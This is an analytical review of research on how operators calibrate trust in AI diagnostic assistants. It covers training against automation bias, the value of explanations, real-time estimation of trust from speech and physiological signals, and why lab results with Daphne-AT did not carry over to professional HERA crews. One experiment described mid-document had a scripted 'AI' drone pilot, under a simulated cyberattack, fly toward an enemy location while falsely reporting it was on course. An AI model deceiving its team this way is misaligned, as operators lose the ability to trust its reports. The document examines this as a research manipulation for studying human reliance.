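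Simulations are also good at revealing mistakes that fear or extra motivation may not fix, such as misreading a gauge after opening it or failing to tell a diseased image from a healthy one. Low stakes are a more serious problem for estimates of how often people skip checks, because an operator in danger will probably skip fewer than a volunteer would, at least while the danger feels real.

Danger can also make the time spent checking more harmful. Participants in the virtual-reality experiment could stand safely in the capsule for as long as they liked, but a crew losing cabin pressure can't. In the earlier example, raising the penalty for a wrong repair from 100 points to 500 made it worth losing 4 points to check. If the leak also made every second of delay five times as harmful, checking would lose the operator 20 points to save an average of 10, and the operator would do better to follow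 the assistant at once. Results from an experiment that makes mistakes dangerous but sets no time limit could therefore overstate how much checking an emergency allows.

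## Training and explanations that aim to correct trust

An operator with no time to check an AI assistant's diagnosis must rely on what they already know about the assistant or on what the screen shows beside its advice. Employers can improve that knowledge through training, and designers can add an explanation to the advice.

The simplest training is to warn operators that the assistant sometimes fails. In the cost model, the warning raises their estimate of how often the advice is wrong, which makes checking look more worthwhile. But if the warning doesn't include an error rate, operators have to guess how far to raise their estimate, and every correct diagnosis they see afterwards is a reason to lower it again. Trainers can also expose operators to failures in a simulator, where they learn to recognise a failure and practise recovering from it.

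A more ambitious course would teach people when to rely on the assistant. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time about valves and 65% of the time about pumps, and advises on each equally often. A wrong repair loses 100 points and a check loses 15. An operator who knows only that the assistant is right 80% of the time expects to lose 20 points by accepting its advice, so they check everything and lose 15 each time. An operator who knows both figures accepts the advice on valves, losing 5 points on average, and checks the advice on pumps, which brings their overall average loss to 10 points.

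Operators receive explanations during the task. A good explanation gives them evidence about the current recommendation, whatever they think of the assistant in general.

### Rehearsing a missed alarm

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared experiencing failures with being warned about them. The analysis covered 23 engineering students who used AFIRA, the diagnostic aid in the AutoCAMS simulation. The students spent four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, then practised with the aid on ten faults on another day. The researchers told all the students that AFIRA might fail and that they should cross-check it.

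For about half of the students, AFIRA raised no alarm for two of the ten practice faults. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. The other students saw AFIRA detect and diagnose all ten faults correctly.

A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. AFIRA handled 11 correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults, and misdiagnosed the last.

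| | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Did not notice the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Did not notice the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

The first two percentages correspond to 2 of 11 people and 8 of 10. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with two of the 23 students missing from the count. The warning alone did little to prepare people for an alarm that stayed silent.

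By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others. One failure during the test seems to have taught them what the others had learned in practice. For a real plant, the benefit of the training would be that people make this first mistake in a simulator.

It is less clear how the training worked. Students who had practised with missed alarms opened about a third more readings when nothing seemed wrong, which suggests they were watching more closely. But the people who noticed the first silent fault had not opened significantly more readings than those who did not. Perhaps the training also taught students to recognise a developing fault in the readings they opened.

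### Why the lesson did not spread

Practice with missed alarms did not make the students check AFIRA's diagnoses more carefully. On average, they opened about 60% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, with no significant difference between the two groups. About 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, split almost equally between the groups.

More checking might well have helped more students catch the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the necessary readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Even so, about a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading that could have proved it wrong.

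Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found the reverse pattern in an experiment with 24 people, also published in 2008. Their trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not look at the readings more often when no alarm was on. Bahner and colleagues caution that the second finding came from an exploratory analysis.

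The trainees' behaviour was reasonable given what they had seen. In the missed-alarm group, AFIRA overlooked two of ten faults in practice, but all eight of its diagnoses were right. On that experience alone, trainees had reason to watch for missed faults and trust the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to distinguish between the aid's functions as desirable, and Lee and See call it specificity. However, AFIRA had a second weakness in the test that it had not had in practice.

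Training people on one kind of automation failure may make another kind more dangerous. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with automation that always worked, sometimes missed faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the automation could overlook a fault but was right whenever it reported one.

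Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to far more errors than missed faults did. The training also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test session. An employer who used trust ratings to judge whether a course had worked could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on when the ratings were collected.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is fair if it means that training does not eliminate the problem, since almost a fifth of the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test. But the results for missed alarms show that training does make a difference.

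#### How many failures to include

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. This is manageable for an aid that raises alarms and identifies their causes, but it would be much harder for an assistant that answers whatever an operator asks, because nobody could list all the ways it might fail.

Trainers also have to exaggerate how often an aid fails. If it is wrong 1% of the time, a trainee who works through ten practice faults has about a 90% chance of never seeing it fail. Making the aid fail on two of the ten solves this, but trainees may then expect it to fail 20% of the time and waste time on unnecessary checks. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling trainees that the aid fails less often in real use.

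Experience with a reliable aid would probably correct the exaggeration, but it might also reduce the caution the course was meant to teach. Bahner and colleagues tested people immediately after practice, and Sauer's team waited only a week. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes regular simulator sessions to teach clinicians when to trust and when to question an AI. The idea comes from aviation, where the paper cites a European Union requirement that pilots spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Some eye surgeons similarly drill for a rare complication during operations. Regular practice seems sensible, but none of these training experiments tested whether repeating a course keeps people careful.

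### Lower expectations or better teamwork

Some AI systems do part of a team's work that their human teammates cannot easily take over. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested two kinds of training for this situation with 30 teams flying a simulated drone. Each team had two participants, a navigator who planned the route and a photographer who photographed targets on the ground. Someone working with the researchers played the third member, the pilot, from another room by following a script, but the participants believed the pilot was a computer program.

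The team communicated by text. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the limits on speed and altitude, the pilot and photographer agreed on settings that would suit the camera, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. If anyone was slow to pass on information, the whole team waited.

All teams saw about half an hour of slides and flew a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received only this basic training. Ten others received calibration training, which was meant to lower their expectations of the pilot and encourage them to persist with it. Their slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted the participants to send their message again.

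The last ten teams received coordination training. Their slides encouraged them to share essential information, and during practice the pilot demonstrated this by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds, compared with 60 seconds in the other two conditions. The researchers hoped that participants would pick up the habit and keep it.

Each team then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures starting in the second. Sometimes the pilot failed, repeatedly asking for information that the team had already sent or flying at the wrong speed and altitude. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot head for an enemy location while reporting that it was on course. At other times the equipment failed, for example when the photographer's screen lost its flight data.

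| Outcome, compared with basic training | Calibration training | Coordination training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | No better | Better (p = 0.024) |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Photographing targets efficiently | No clear difference (p = 0.17) | Better (p = 0.007) |
| Agreeing with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | Higher (p = 0.002) | No clear difference (p = 0.16) |

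Calibration training changed trust but did not improve performance. Performance did improve with coordination training, which had no clear effect on trust. Teams with coordination training also sent more information per request, so they seem to have picked up the pilot's habit.

The p-value overstates the evidence for the result on photographing targets, because the test treats hundreds of targets as independent when they came from only 30 teams. The evidence on the pilot's failures is also limited, because each team faced only three, which gives 30 attempts for each kind of training.

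Johnson and colleagues suggest that trust was steadier because calibration training had prepared people for failures. This is plausible, but steady trust is not necessarily well calibrated. The participants gave their final ratings just after the cyberattack mission, in which the pilot sent them false reports. Some may have kept trusting it because they expected occasional failures, and others because they never noticed the deception. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no effect of training, so the evidence for a change in trust comes from a single question.

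Even perfectly calibrated trust might not have helped these teams much. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could steer, so a participant who doubted it could either keep working with it or give up. When the pilot misunderstood a message, the remedy was to keep sending it accurate information. Calibration training included some practice at this, prompted by a researcher, but coordination training made the timely exchange of information a habit. Calibration training might be more useful to an operator who can reject the AI's advice and act on their own diagnosis.

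### What an explanation can change

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) examined how different types of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and people's preferences in a spaceflight simulator. Separating these outcomes makes sense because an explanation can improve one and worsen another.

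Suppose an assistant attributes a fall in pressure to a leaking valve. It could add that the pattern resembles earlier leaks, or it could show the flow through the valve beside the normal value. Either might raise trust. The flow reading also improves situation awareness because it gives the operator information about the plant, whereas the comparison with earlier leaks mostly shows how the assistant reached its answer. Both take time to read, but the flow reading may save the operator from opening another screen, so it could reduce workload overall.

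People don't always trust an agent more when it explains itself. In one experiment, participants thought the AI teammate that explained less was more trustworthy and more competent. Higher average trust would not prove that an explanation is good. A useful explanation should raise trust in right recommendations and lower it in wrong ones, so it could leave average trust unchanged.

Correct reliance should be counted separately. In the earlier invented case, 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and a person accepts 76 of those and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Suppose persuasive explanations lead the same person to accept all 80 right recommendations and 19 wrong ones.

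| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance | 5% | 0% |
| Overreliance | 75% | 95% |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 81 |

The person makes as many correct decisions as before, and might well report more trust and less workload. But they catch only one of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of five. If making a wrong repair is more dangerous than rejecting good advice, the explanations have made the plant less safe.

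Researchers can count overreliance and underreliance most easily when people accept or reject specific advice. Only six of the studies (35%) reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* asked people to respond to an agent's proposals. In one, a system offered two plans for sending an unmanned vehicle to search an area. The plans differed in travel time, search time and fuel use, and people had to check them against criteria and choose the better one. An explanation that listed those figures side by side would spare people much of the checking.

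### When reading pays

An operator can accept a recommendation at once, read the explanation, or check the underlying data. Suppose again that the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a wrong repair loses 100 points. A full check finds every error and loses 4 points on a quiet shift or 15 on a busy one. Reading the explanation takes a fifth as long, so it loses 0.8 or 3 points. The table adds these losses to the average loss from errors that go undetected.

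| What the operator does | Average loss, quiet shift | Average loss, busy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 10 | 10 |
| Reads an explanation that exposes 60% of errors | 4.8 | 7 |
| Reads an explanation that exposes 20% of errors | 8.8 | 11 |
| Makes a full check | 4 | 15 |

On the quiet shift, the full check is best and the operator needs neither explanation. On the busy shift, the better explanation is the best choice because it helps the operator find most of the errors with a fraction of the effort of a full check. Using the weaker explanation is worse than accepting the advice without checking it, because it takes as long to read as the better one but leaves most of the errors in place.

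Reading an explanation, like checking, is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger average loss than it adds, and it can prevent only the losses from errors that the explanation exposes. If an assistant is wrong only 2% of the time, accepting its advice at once loses an average of 2 points. Reading loses 3 points on a busy shift, so it would not be worthwhile even if the explanation exposed every error. Reading becomes more useful as the advice becomes more doubtful. This fits a result in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, where people diagnosing spacecraft faults with an AI benefited most from advanced explanations when the diagnosis was uncertain.

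The model leaves out two ways an explanation can do harm. A confusing explanation may lead people to reject good advice, and a convincing one may lead an operator to skip a full check they had time to make. On the quiet shift, an operator who read the weaker explanation and skipped the check would lose 8.8 points instead of 4.

Explanations expose the most errors when they show evidence that could contradict the advice. Some AFIRA users opened the nitrogen flow reading but later misreported it, and showing them the expected and actual flow together might have helped. It would not help if a faulty sensor had caused the wrong diagnosis, because the explanation would show the same false reading and seem to confirm the diagnosis.

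Designers can also save operators time by showing the recommendation first, with the one or two decisive readings beside it and the full reasoning a click away. They could show the longer explanation automatically only when the advice is more likely to be wrong, for instance because two sensors disagree. They could also vary the explanation according to how much the operator seems to trust the assistant, but the system would then need to estimate that trust while the operator is working.

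## Estimating a person's trust during the task

An assistant could ask operators how much they trust it, but they may not have time to answer. At five seconds a question, the 12-item questionnaire by Jian and colleagues takes a minute, which the operator could spend checking the readings. The questionnaire also gives a single score for a period that may have included both good and bad advice. One question on a sliding scale is quicker, but the assistant would have to ask it repeatedly to track changes in trust.

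Researchers have therefore tried to estimate trust from things people do anyway, such as talking, pressing buttons and breathing.

### From signals to a predicted rating

To build an estimator, researchers record these signals while volunteers work with an automated system. They periodically ask the volunteers to rate their trust, and pair each rating with the signals recorded just before it. They then fit a model that predicts the ratings from the signals. If the predictions are good enough, later operators can work without stopping to rate their trust.

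A model can also include how trust responds to the machine's performance. The model in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) allows good and bad performance to affect a supervisor's trust by different amounts, and accounts for gaps in communication between the supervisor and the machine.

A model usually does best on the data it was trained on, because it picks up chance patterns in that data as well as real ones. Researchers therefore hold some data back for testing. They can hold back a few trials from everyone to test whether the model works for people it already has data on, or hold back all the data from some people to test whether it works for someone new. The second test is usually harder because people also differ in ways unrelated to trust. One person's heart may race at every alarm, while another may always press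 buttons slowly.

Most of these studies score a model by R². On data held back for testing, a score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average rating every time, and a negative score means it does worse.

### Words and tone of voice

In the habitat experiment, Li used participants' spoken answers to Bucky's questions to predict their scores on the trust questionnaire. The 1,806 recordings lasted about eight seconds on average. Li kept only answers that contained emotional words and dropped those that merely named the chosen procedure, which left 810 utterances.

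Software extracted 20 features from each utterance. Seven described the words, including how many there were and how positive they were. The positivity score accounted for nearby words, so "happy" counted as negative if "not" came before it. The other 13 described the sound, such as the pitch of the voice and its formants, which are resonances that change as a speaker moves the tongue and lips.

Li compared eight kinds of model, and the best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The forest's adjusted R², which penalizes extra features, was 0.71 with words and voice together, 0.34 with words alone and 0.32 with voice alone. Combining them may have helped because the forest could use the two jointly, for instance by treating the same tone of voice differently in praise and in a complaint.

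Li reports a typical error of 0.56 and presents it as a difference in trust scores. But Li standardised the ratings first, so the unit is probably standard deviations. An error of 0.56 standard deviations is about three-quarters of a point on the questionnaire's seven-point scale.

Positivity was the most useful feature. Among the voice features, higher first and second formants were associated with higher trust. Li suggests that people who trusted Bucky may have felt more positive and excited, smiled as they spoke, or used words with different vowels. If the vowels are the reason, some of the voice features are measuring vocabulary and may fail in a task where people use different words.

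#### Keeping each speaker in one group

Each person supplied about 34 of the utterances. If one person's utterances had been split between the training and test data, the model could have learned to recognise the voice and predict that speaker's usual rating, a problem called leakage. If some people tended to give higher ratings than others, such a model could have scored well without detecting any change in anyone's trust.

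Li prevented this by dividing the people, rather than the utterances, into ten groups called folds. The model trained on nine folds and predicted the ratings of the two or three people in the tenth, and Li rotated the folds until everyone had been in the test group. Li ran the whole procedure three times.

The score of 0.71 is therefore evidence that the method can work for new speakers doing the same task with the same assistant. All 24 participants managed carbon dioxide removal and answered the same few questions. Some of the model's success may come from detecting which version of Bucky a person had just used, since people complained about errors mainly when Bucky had made them. The version alone would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings. That clue might disappear with another agent, or with one that failed less obviously.

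Li has also not shown that the method works in free conversation. Participants answered direct questions about Bucky's performance after each event, so the assistant still interrupted them, though aloud. A crew member reading out a pressure or asking for a tool may use no emotional words, and the model cannot handle such utterances. The speech-to-text software was also only about 70% accurate. Two researchers checked the text by hand, which would be impractical during a mission.

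### Button presses, heartbeats and eye movements

A laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder has studied signals that don't require people to speak. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) started with the time a person takes to make a decision, which is very easy to collect.

Fifteen participants docked a simulated spacecraft 12 times. After 50 seconds of steering, they had to match the space station's voltage by choosing 100 or 200 volts. An automated system recommended one of the two and was right in nine of the 12 trials. A gauge also showed the voltage, but it was noisy at first, and participants who waited for better evidence lost part of a speed bonus. Participants rated their trust before finding out whether they had chosen correctly.

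People who took longer to decide tended to report less trust, with each extra second associated with a rating 2.1 points lower on a scale from 12 to 84. But decision time predicted trust only weakly, perhaps because people also hesitate when a gauge is hard to read. The researchers then added information about the task to the model, such as how strongly the gauge had supported the recommendation, and finally each person's background, including a complacency score. The table shows the R² for each model.

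| Information in the model | Data used to build it | New trials, same people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Decision time and task | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Decision time, task and background | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Decision time and task, weighted separately for each person | 0.78 | 0.22 | Not possible |

The last model fitted the data it was trained on best but predicted new trials poorly, probably because 12 trials are too few to estimate separate weights for each person. It can't make predictions for new people because it has no weights for them.

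These scores also leave out two participants whose trust ratings hardly varied. Kintz and colleagues excluded them to simplify the analysis. But a control room may well employ people whose trust stays high whatever the assistant does, and it would be useful to know whether the model can identify them.

#### Models for new operators

A background questionnaire takes time, and operators may not want to share their answers with their employer. Richardson and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate trust without one in *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*. Ten people supervised the life-support system of a simulated space habitat while sensors recorded their heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, blinks and pupils. An automated system recommended a response to each fault, and its recommendation was wrong in four of each person's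 15 trials.

One model used no background information and only signals that would be available at the time. Its R² for trust was 0.67 on the data used to fit it and 0.58 on people left out of the fitting. For workload, the R² was 0.60 and 0.46, respectively. Adding background information and signals from the whole experiment raised the R² for trust on the fitting data by only 0.04.

The result for new people is probably too high. The researchers calculated 23 versions of each measurement, for example by subtracting a person's resting heart rate, and also considered combinations of them. That made hundreds of possible predictors for only 149 trust ratings, so some would match the ratings by luck. The researchers chose the predictors using data from all ten people, then left out one person at a time to recalculate the weights, so the people treated as new had already influenced which predictors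 the model used.

Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran their procedure on random numbers to see how well it could do by chance. It reached an R² of 0.153 on its own data. This suggests that luck doesn't explain most of the result, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on an eleventh person.

#### Trust every 45 seconds

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025) avoided this problem, but tested its model mainly on people already in its data. Twelve people looked for troop movements in simulated satellite data with an automated system that was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others. The task paused every 45 seconds for a single trust rating. Four sessions on separate days produced 192 ratings per person, or 2,304 in all.

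The researchers added two kinds of brain recording to the sensors from the habitat study. They also counted how often a person took actions such as reviewing the system's evidence or disagreeing with it. Before choosing any predictors, they set aside one of the six trials in each session. The model's R² was 0.83 on the data used to build it and 0.64 on the trials set aside, with a typical error of 13% of the scale.

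When the researchers held back all of a person's data instead, the predictions got worse, though they don't report by how much. The final model included age, race and several personality scores. With only 12 people, a model can use such details to identify each person and learn their usual level of trust, which helps it track those same people but not anyone new.

The model also did worse for people whose ratings changed sharply from moment to moment. This is a significant weakness because an estimator would be most useful just after an operator's trust has changed.

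Other mental states are similarly hard to predict. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants*, a study of 31 people from the same university, describes the difficulty of predicting situation awareness in pilots who supplied no training data.

An employer could ask every operator to do a few rated sessions in a simulator before relying on such a model. That might be worthwhile for a small crew who will work with one system for months, but it would be harder to justify for a hospital that brings in temporary staff every night.

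### When the system acts on the estimate

Some researchers want the assistant to change its behaviour in response to their estimate of a person's trust. *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, a Purdue University dissertation, models trust and workload together so that a decision aid can respond to both in real time.

*Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Huertas, 2025) describes an adaptive system that the Boulder laboratory built for its simulated habitat. The system switched between modes that differed in how much it explained and how much it did by itself, based on estimates of the operator's trust, workload and situation awareness. Those estimates had limited accuracy, possibly because the laboratory had trained the estimation model on data from people whose assistant did not adapt.

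An assistant that adapts to estimated trust can distort the estimate. Suppose it uses the rule from the docking study, in which each extra second before a decision lowers estimated trust by 2.1 points, and adds an explanation whenever the estimate is low. If the explanation takes five seconds to read, the estimate will fall by another 10.5 points even if the operator's trust hasn't changed, and the assistant may then explain still more. Data from a fixed system contain no examples of this loop, so a model trained on them can't learn to allow for it.

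Huertas compared two groups to see whether changing modes made people harder to predict. The system used one mode throughout each trial for 14 people, and chose a mode at random for every warning for another ten. Models trained and tested within each group had almost the same average error for trust, 8.77 and 8.88 points on the scale from 12 to 84. For workload, the error was 1.25 points in the first group and 1.68 in the second, on a ten-point scale.

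This comparison doesn't show why the adaptive system's estimates were poor. Finding out would require training a model on the first group and testing it on the second. Even that test wouldn't capture the feedback loop between the operator and the adaptive system, because random changes don't depend on what the operator does.

Huertas got the most consistent results by combining the groups. Models trained on 17 people and tested on the other seven had an average error of 8.75 points in estimating trust, compared with 18.19 for always guessing the middle of the scale. But most people seem to have given ratings well above the middle, so always guessing the average rating would probably also have been more accurate than guessing the middle.

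These models used only the system's mode, the events in the simulation and the operator's actions. An earlier comparison in the same laboratory had found that this combination worked best for new people, and that adding eye tracking and background information did not improve it. But in the docking study, background information helped more than anything else. Because each study had so few people, a complacency score that fits one group by chance may be inaccurate for the next.

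#### A lever that barely moves

Huertas calculated that switching between this system's available modes could change a person's trust by at most about 0.7 points on a scale that spans 72. Even with a perfect estimate of an operator's trust, the system could therefore have done little to correct it.

Huertas proposes new modes with stronger effects. In one, operators could ask what would happen if they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and the system would simulate the result correctly even when the recommendation was wrong. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment because they know the right answer. A real assistant that could simulate results that reliably should use them to correct its advice before giving it.

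*A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction*, which covers systems that adapt to workload, reports that the field still lacks, among other things, tests in real operations and models that work across users.

### Accurate estimates of misplaced trust

An estimate of an operator's trust is not enough to decide whether to intervene, because it contains no information about whether the assistant's advice is right. Suppose an estimator correctly predicts that an operator would rate their trust in the assistant 6 out of 7. There may be no reason to intervene if the assistant is right about the current kind of fault 99% of the time, but the operator may need a warning if it is right 60% of the time.

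The assistant would also need to estimate the probability that its advice was wrong. But it could then show every operator that probability, or the two sensors that disagree, without estimating anyone's trust. A trust estimate would still help determine whom to interrupt. On a busy shift, the assistant could sound a tone for an operator who was likely to accept the advice unchecked, and leave alone one who already doubted it.

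An assistant that treats low trust as a fault to repair could do harm. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a system could explain its recommendations when the operator's trust is "too low", but a low rating doesn't show whether the operator should trust the system more. In the second AFIRA experiment, the early failure that lowered people's trust also seems to have made them more careful, so restoring their trust might have made them less careful again.

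Trust ratings also do not always match behavior. Army aviators' ratings did not predict how much they used automation, so an estimator that reproduced those ratings perfectly might still not have shown who was about to hand over a task.

Researchers could train a model to predict errors in reliance instead. In the docking study, participants accepted ten of the 45 wrong recommendations (22% overreliance) and never rejected a right one (zero underreliance). Kintz and colleagues could count these errors because they knew the correct voltage. Instructors running a simulator also know the correct answers, so they could record the same signals, insert wrong advice, and look for patterns that appear just before someone accepts it. Ten errors are far too few to build such a model, so the instructors would need many more sessions, and they would still have to test the model on operators who had contributed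 none of the data.

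## From laboratory volunteers to trained crews and operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students or other volunteers who learned a simulator in a few hours. A plant manager reading the results wants to know whether they apply to people who have run the same plant for years. Researchers call this the problem of transfer, which is whether a finding from one group, task or setting holds in another.

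### Adjusting for who took part

If experience changes how strongly people respond to something, the average response depends on how many experienced people are in the group:

Effect in the new setting = (effect in novices × share of novices) + (effect in experts × share of experts)

Suppose that when an assistant becomes unreliable, the share of its recommendations that people check rises by 30 percentage points among novices and 10 points among experts. In a laboratory sample where 90% of participants are novices and the rest are experts, the average increase is 27 + 1 = 28 points. In a control room where 10% of operators are novices, it is 3 + 9 = 12 points. A manager who applied the laboratory figure to the control room would expect more than twice the real increase.

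The calculation needs a figure for experts, but many experiments include no experts. A manager who has only the novices' figure of 30 points must guess how experts would respond. If the experts' figure is between 0 and 30 points, the control room's average could be anything from 3 to 30 points. Including a few experts in the sample does not help much. If 10% of the participants in a 40-person study are experts, those four people would account for 90% of the weight in the control room's estimate. If individual experts' responses had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average would be 10 points, as large as the effect itself.

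The calculation also fails if the new setting changes how each group responds. If the control room is so busy that everyone's response is half as large, novices will check 15 points more and experts 5 points more, and the average will be 6 points instead of 12. Reweighting the laboratory sample can't reveal this, because nobody in the laboratory worked under those conditions. Real danger, which simulations lack, could change the response in the same way.

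### Daphne-AT and the students

Researchers have tested Daphne-AT, an assistant for diagnosing and fixing spacecraft faults, with both students and professional crews. Daniel Selva's team at Texas A&M University began developing it in 2018 for crews bound for Mars, who could wait up to 45 minutes for a reply from Earth. Daphne-AT reads life-support measurements, raises an alarm when one leaves its normal range, suggests causes and finds the procedure for fixing them.

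*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, by Josan, Dutta and colleagues, describes a test with 12 people who had science or engineering backgrounds and an average age of about 25. In a virtual copy of a NASA habitat, each participant tried to fix five faults with the assistant in one session and five without it in the other.

| Average | With Daphne-AT | Without | p-value |
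|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 5.19 | 4.41 | 0.052 |

The assistant clearly helped these students fix more faults with less effort. Its effect on situation awareness is less certain. The later journal article, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant change in the total situation awareness score, although two of its parts improved. Participants felt that the task demanded less of their attention and that they understood the situation better. They were rating themselves, however, so they couldn't report problems they had failed to notice.

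More than 70% of the students rated Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy on the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. Their trust was reasonable because the assistant was almost always right in this experiment, and a student who followed it blindly would have done very well. The experiment therefore measured how much a good assistant helps beginners, but it could not measure overreliance.

#### Adding explanations and errors

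A later study by the same team, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), did vary how often the agent was right. It randomly assigned 30 people to an agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed faults in one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, people performed better, trusted the agent more, felt more confident and reported better situation awareness. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust.

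Trust rose with explanations but apparently did not follow accuracy, which is worrying for calibration. However, the study could detect an effect of explanations more easily than an effect of accuracy. Everyone worked both with and without explanations, so the researchers could compare each person's trust in the two conditions. Each person met only one level of accuracy, so the researchers had to compare accuracy levels between groups of about ten people who used the questionnaire in their own ways. Li, who had everyone use both versions of Bucky, did find a clear difference in trust. Selva has also said that in his team's later studies, trust rose and fell as Daphne got things right or wrong. In the explanation study, participants may well have noticed errors as they happened, even though the group averages were too uncertain to show it.

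Performance was better with explanations, which is encouraging, but this result is an average over all three levels of accuracy and could hide an increase in overreliance like the one in the earlier example of persuasive explanations.

### The professional crews

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a habitat at the Johnson Space Center where crews of four spend 45 days at a time on simulated space missions. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first mission with the virtual assistant Daphne-AT, in late 2021. Each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, again with the assistant for half of them.

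At that stage, Selva and colleagues described all their results as significant improvements, though it is unclear whether those results included the first four crew members. In the later HERA results, however, Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long the professionals took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering. In an interview published as TWiT's *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (2025), Selva called the difference between the laboratory and HERA one of the project's main surprises.

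Neither account gives the size of the difference in HERA or its margin of error, so a modest benefit remains possible. The number of participants is also uncertain. Texas A&M Engineering counts eight crews of four, or 32 people, while *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports on 16 people from four missions. Selva mentions two studies at HERA, so the larger figure may cover both.

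Josan's figures give little support to the obvious explanation that experienced people trusted the assistant less. The average trust score was 30.67 for the students and 25.95 for the HERA crews when they worked alone, with standard errors of about 3 on each. A gap that size could easily be due to chance, and Selva says his team found no significant difference in trust between the groups. The scores can't be the usual total of the 12 items, which runs from 12 to 84, because a total of 30.67 would mean clear distrust and most of the students called Daphne-AT trustworthy. The scores are therefore useful for comparing these groups with each other, but not with people in other experiments.

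When the HERA crews worked together, their average trust score was 30.60, almost the same as the students'. Talking to crewmates may have raised it. But if the later missions followed the plan of the first, the group sessions came second and involved harder faults, so the crews also had more time to get used to the assistant and needed it more.

#### What else was different

Josan (2024), in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, calls the students novices and the HERA crews experts. Much more than experience changed between the two settings, so the results should not go straight into the transfer formula as a large benefit for novices and almost none for experts.

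| | Laboratory | HERA |
|---|---|---|
| People | Graduate students | Engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals |
| Time with the assistant | About two hours | Spread over 45 days |
| Help when Daphne-AT was off | A manual of about ten pages | A one-page emergency chart |
| Equipment | A virtual copy of the habitat | The habitat itself |
| Who worked on the faults | Individuals | Individuals, then whole crews |

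Calling the HERA crews "experts" could mislead. A nurse or an airline pilot has years of experience in a demanding job, but not in repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber. The crews certainly had more training on this habitat and more practice with this assistant. Selva also points out that his team had only a limited number of faults to present, so crew members may have come to recognise some of them.

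The emergency chart may matter most. It comes from real space station operations and matches each pattern of symptoms, such as high carbon dioxide with low oxygen and high humidity, to a cause and a procedure. For a familiar fault, the chart does much of what Daphne-AT does, and reading one page may be faster than using a computer. Selva favours the explanation that the chart is enough for simple or recurring faults, and that an assistant becomes useful when the fault is complex or unknown.

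An assistant's benefit is measured against what people can do without it, so it shrinks when the alternative improves. The students resolved 4.1 faults with Daphne-AT and 2.7 with the manual, a benefit of 1.4. If they had resolved 4.0 with the emergency chart, the benefit would have been only 0.1, with no change in their experience or in the assistant. The team could separate the two explanations by giving the chart to some students and the manual to some professionals. If the chart is responsible, Daphne-AT will add little for anyone who has the chart, whether student or professional.

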